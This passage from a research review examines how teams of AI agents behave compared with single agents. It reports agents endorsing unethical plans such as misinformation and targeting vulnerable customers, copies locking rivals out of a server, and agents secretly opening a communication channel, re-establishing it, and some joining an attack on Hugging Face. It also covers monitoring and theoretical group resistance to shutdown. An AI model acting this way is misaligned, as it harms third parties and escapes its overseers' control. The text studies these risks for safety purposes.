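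In other cases, some agents noticed the problem. Colleagues ignored emails from consultants who objected, then stopped writing to them. In one news run, an agent that had developed a balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation without pointing out the conflict. One organization advised the bank to focus on low-income zip codes and, because some agents had raised concerns, to keep records that would help defend it against regulators. Its proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 for business and 2.5 for ethics. A single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed another strategy, which scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics.

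More communication alone would not fix these cases, because the agents who ignored the warnings had already received them.

### Refusals, scoring, prompts and effort

Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations. Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal gets a perfect score. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the average gap for Opus 4.1 in the consultancy fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale.

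The language-model judge may have exaggerated the gap somewhat. Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals by the effects they would have if carried out. Their ratings averaged 0.38 for organizations and 0.72 for single agents, a gap of 0.34, compared with 0.43 for the judge. The raters were crowdworkers, so their ratings show that laypeople also see a gap, but not whether experts in ethics would.

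Role-playing doesn't easily explain the difference either, because the single consultant also received a list of the roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. The layout of the organization mattered little across 90 consultancies with three to 16 agents. Prompts mattered more. Consultancies where more agents were told to ignore ethics scored lower on ethics and higher on business.

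Still, the comparison changes several things at once. An agent in an organization has a narrower job, may know less, and gets requests for help from other agents. Shen and colleagues suggest that these requests matter, because agents trained to be helpful tended to add caveats to another agent's unethical plan instead of rejecting it. Giving every agent the full assignment and its limits, without changing their roles, would help separate these factors.

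In the software tasks, organizations may also score lower on ethics because they search more widely. Single agents working on the sepsis program most often asked a language model for a decision without giving it any examples. With Opus 4.5, this approach treated everyone by default, which earns a high ethics score with little effort. Organizations tried more methods and found cheaper programs that missed more cases. Because the task requires trading off cost and safety, a team that is better at cutting costs will usually look less ethical, even if all its agents know the limits.

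The Opus 4.5 results suggest that dividing the work is not enough to cause a large gap between teams and single agents. The Opus 4.5 consultancies also split their assignments among specialists, yet their ethics scores nearly matched those of single agents. Better training can apparently preserve a limit when agents divide the work, although it did not close the gap in the news task.

### Larger teams at work

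Developers have also run larger teams on long projects. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a smaller team had first completed earlier in the year. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is about 15,000 pages long. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes agents that wrote a program to translate C code into machine instructions.

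| Project | Agents | Length | What the agents shared | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | A graph of statements to prove | Occasional comments on priorities |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | A database and a code repository | None during the run |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | An initial blueprint | Engineers and mathematicians |
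| C compiler | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | A codebase | No active intervention |

In the second Fermat run, one agent led and 999 helped. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, so they had something close to the shared memory in the coordinator proof. Nobody told them how to organize themselves beyond these two roles, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Automatic messages also reminded the lead 19 times how much time remained.

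Each agent worked on an isolated machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterward. The run therefore shows what a large team can do under close supervision, but not how the team would behave without it.

The problems Martin describes mostly concern coordination and computing capacity. Early attempts at the first proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state, until the team moved to a platform that recorded which statements were ready to work on. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin says that a researcher directed the first proof, but according to Anthropic's technical report, humans only commented on priorities and offered encouragement.

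People were more involved in Axiom's project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start. Axiom found 34 noteworthy points where the formal proof had to depart from the published record because of problems in the human literature, not misconduct by the agents.

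Formal mathematics suits large teams because a computer checks every step, and a proof assembled from correct parts is correct. Work assembled from ethically acceptable parts can still be unethical, as the advertising and late fees showed. These projects are good evidence that large teams can pursue a difficult common goal, but they reveal little about whether such teams respect limits that no program checks.

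Teams also coordinate less well when their members' work is more interdependent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents. Each team spent 12 hours building a computer game, and all the games were poor. With 80 agents, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because the agents on each team stayed out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still completed most of their changes.

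### Tests of power-seeking by a team

No published experiment appears to test whether a team with a common goal acts as a unit to gather resources or permissions, or to resist shutdown. In August 2026, Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The exceptions in developers' reports on new models were some basic capability tests and a simulated business competition.

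*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows theoretically that agents that are each corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and shutdown, can become incorrigible as a group when they respond strategically to one another. Testing agents one at a time is therefore not enough to establish that a team is corrigible, but the result does not show how often real teams would resist.

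Anthropic came closest to such a test with agents that had conflicting goals. Three copies of a model shared access to a server, and each had instructions to rewrite a program in a different language. In many runs, one copy ended the conflict by taking away the others' access. Most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. These agents seized permissions from rivals, and a team with one goal would not have the same reason to do so.

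Heavy use of resources isn't good evidence of a team-level plan either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that behave alike can exhaust a resource even when this makes all of them worse off.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acquired a communication channel that nobody had given them, much as the robots in the lamp environment would acquire a radio in pursuit of many goals.

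However, the incident did not test whether the agents would resist shutdown. Anderson notes that OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board and that the agents later re-established it, but OpenAI had not noticed the board, so clearing it was not an order to stop. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and used models with reduced refusals. Before the incident, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) had cited a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current AI systems.

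All of this is weak evidence about theorems on optimal joint policies, because developers mostly did not train these teams as one system. They trained a model and then assigned roles to its copies with prompts, so no training process searched for the team's best joint policy. That is starting to change. Anderson reports that developers now train models to work as sub-agents under an orchestrator, and that OpenAI believes this training made its agents more willing to defer to one another.

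In a direct test, researchers would give teams of agents trained together many different goals, order one member to stop, and record whether the others stop too. Running a single agent with the same goals and tools would show how much of any resistance comes from the team.
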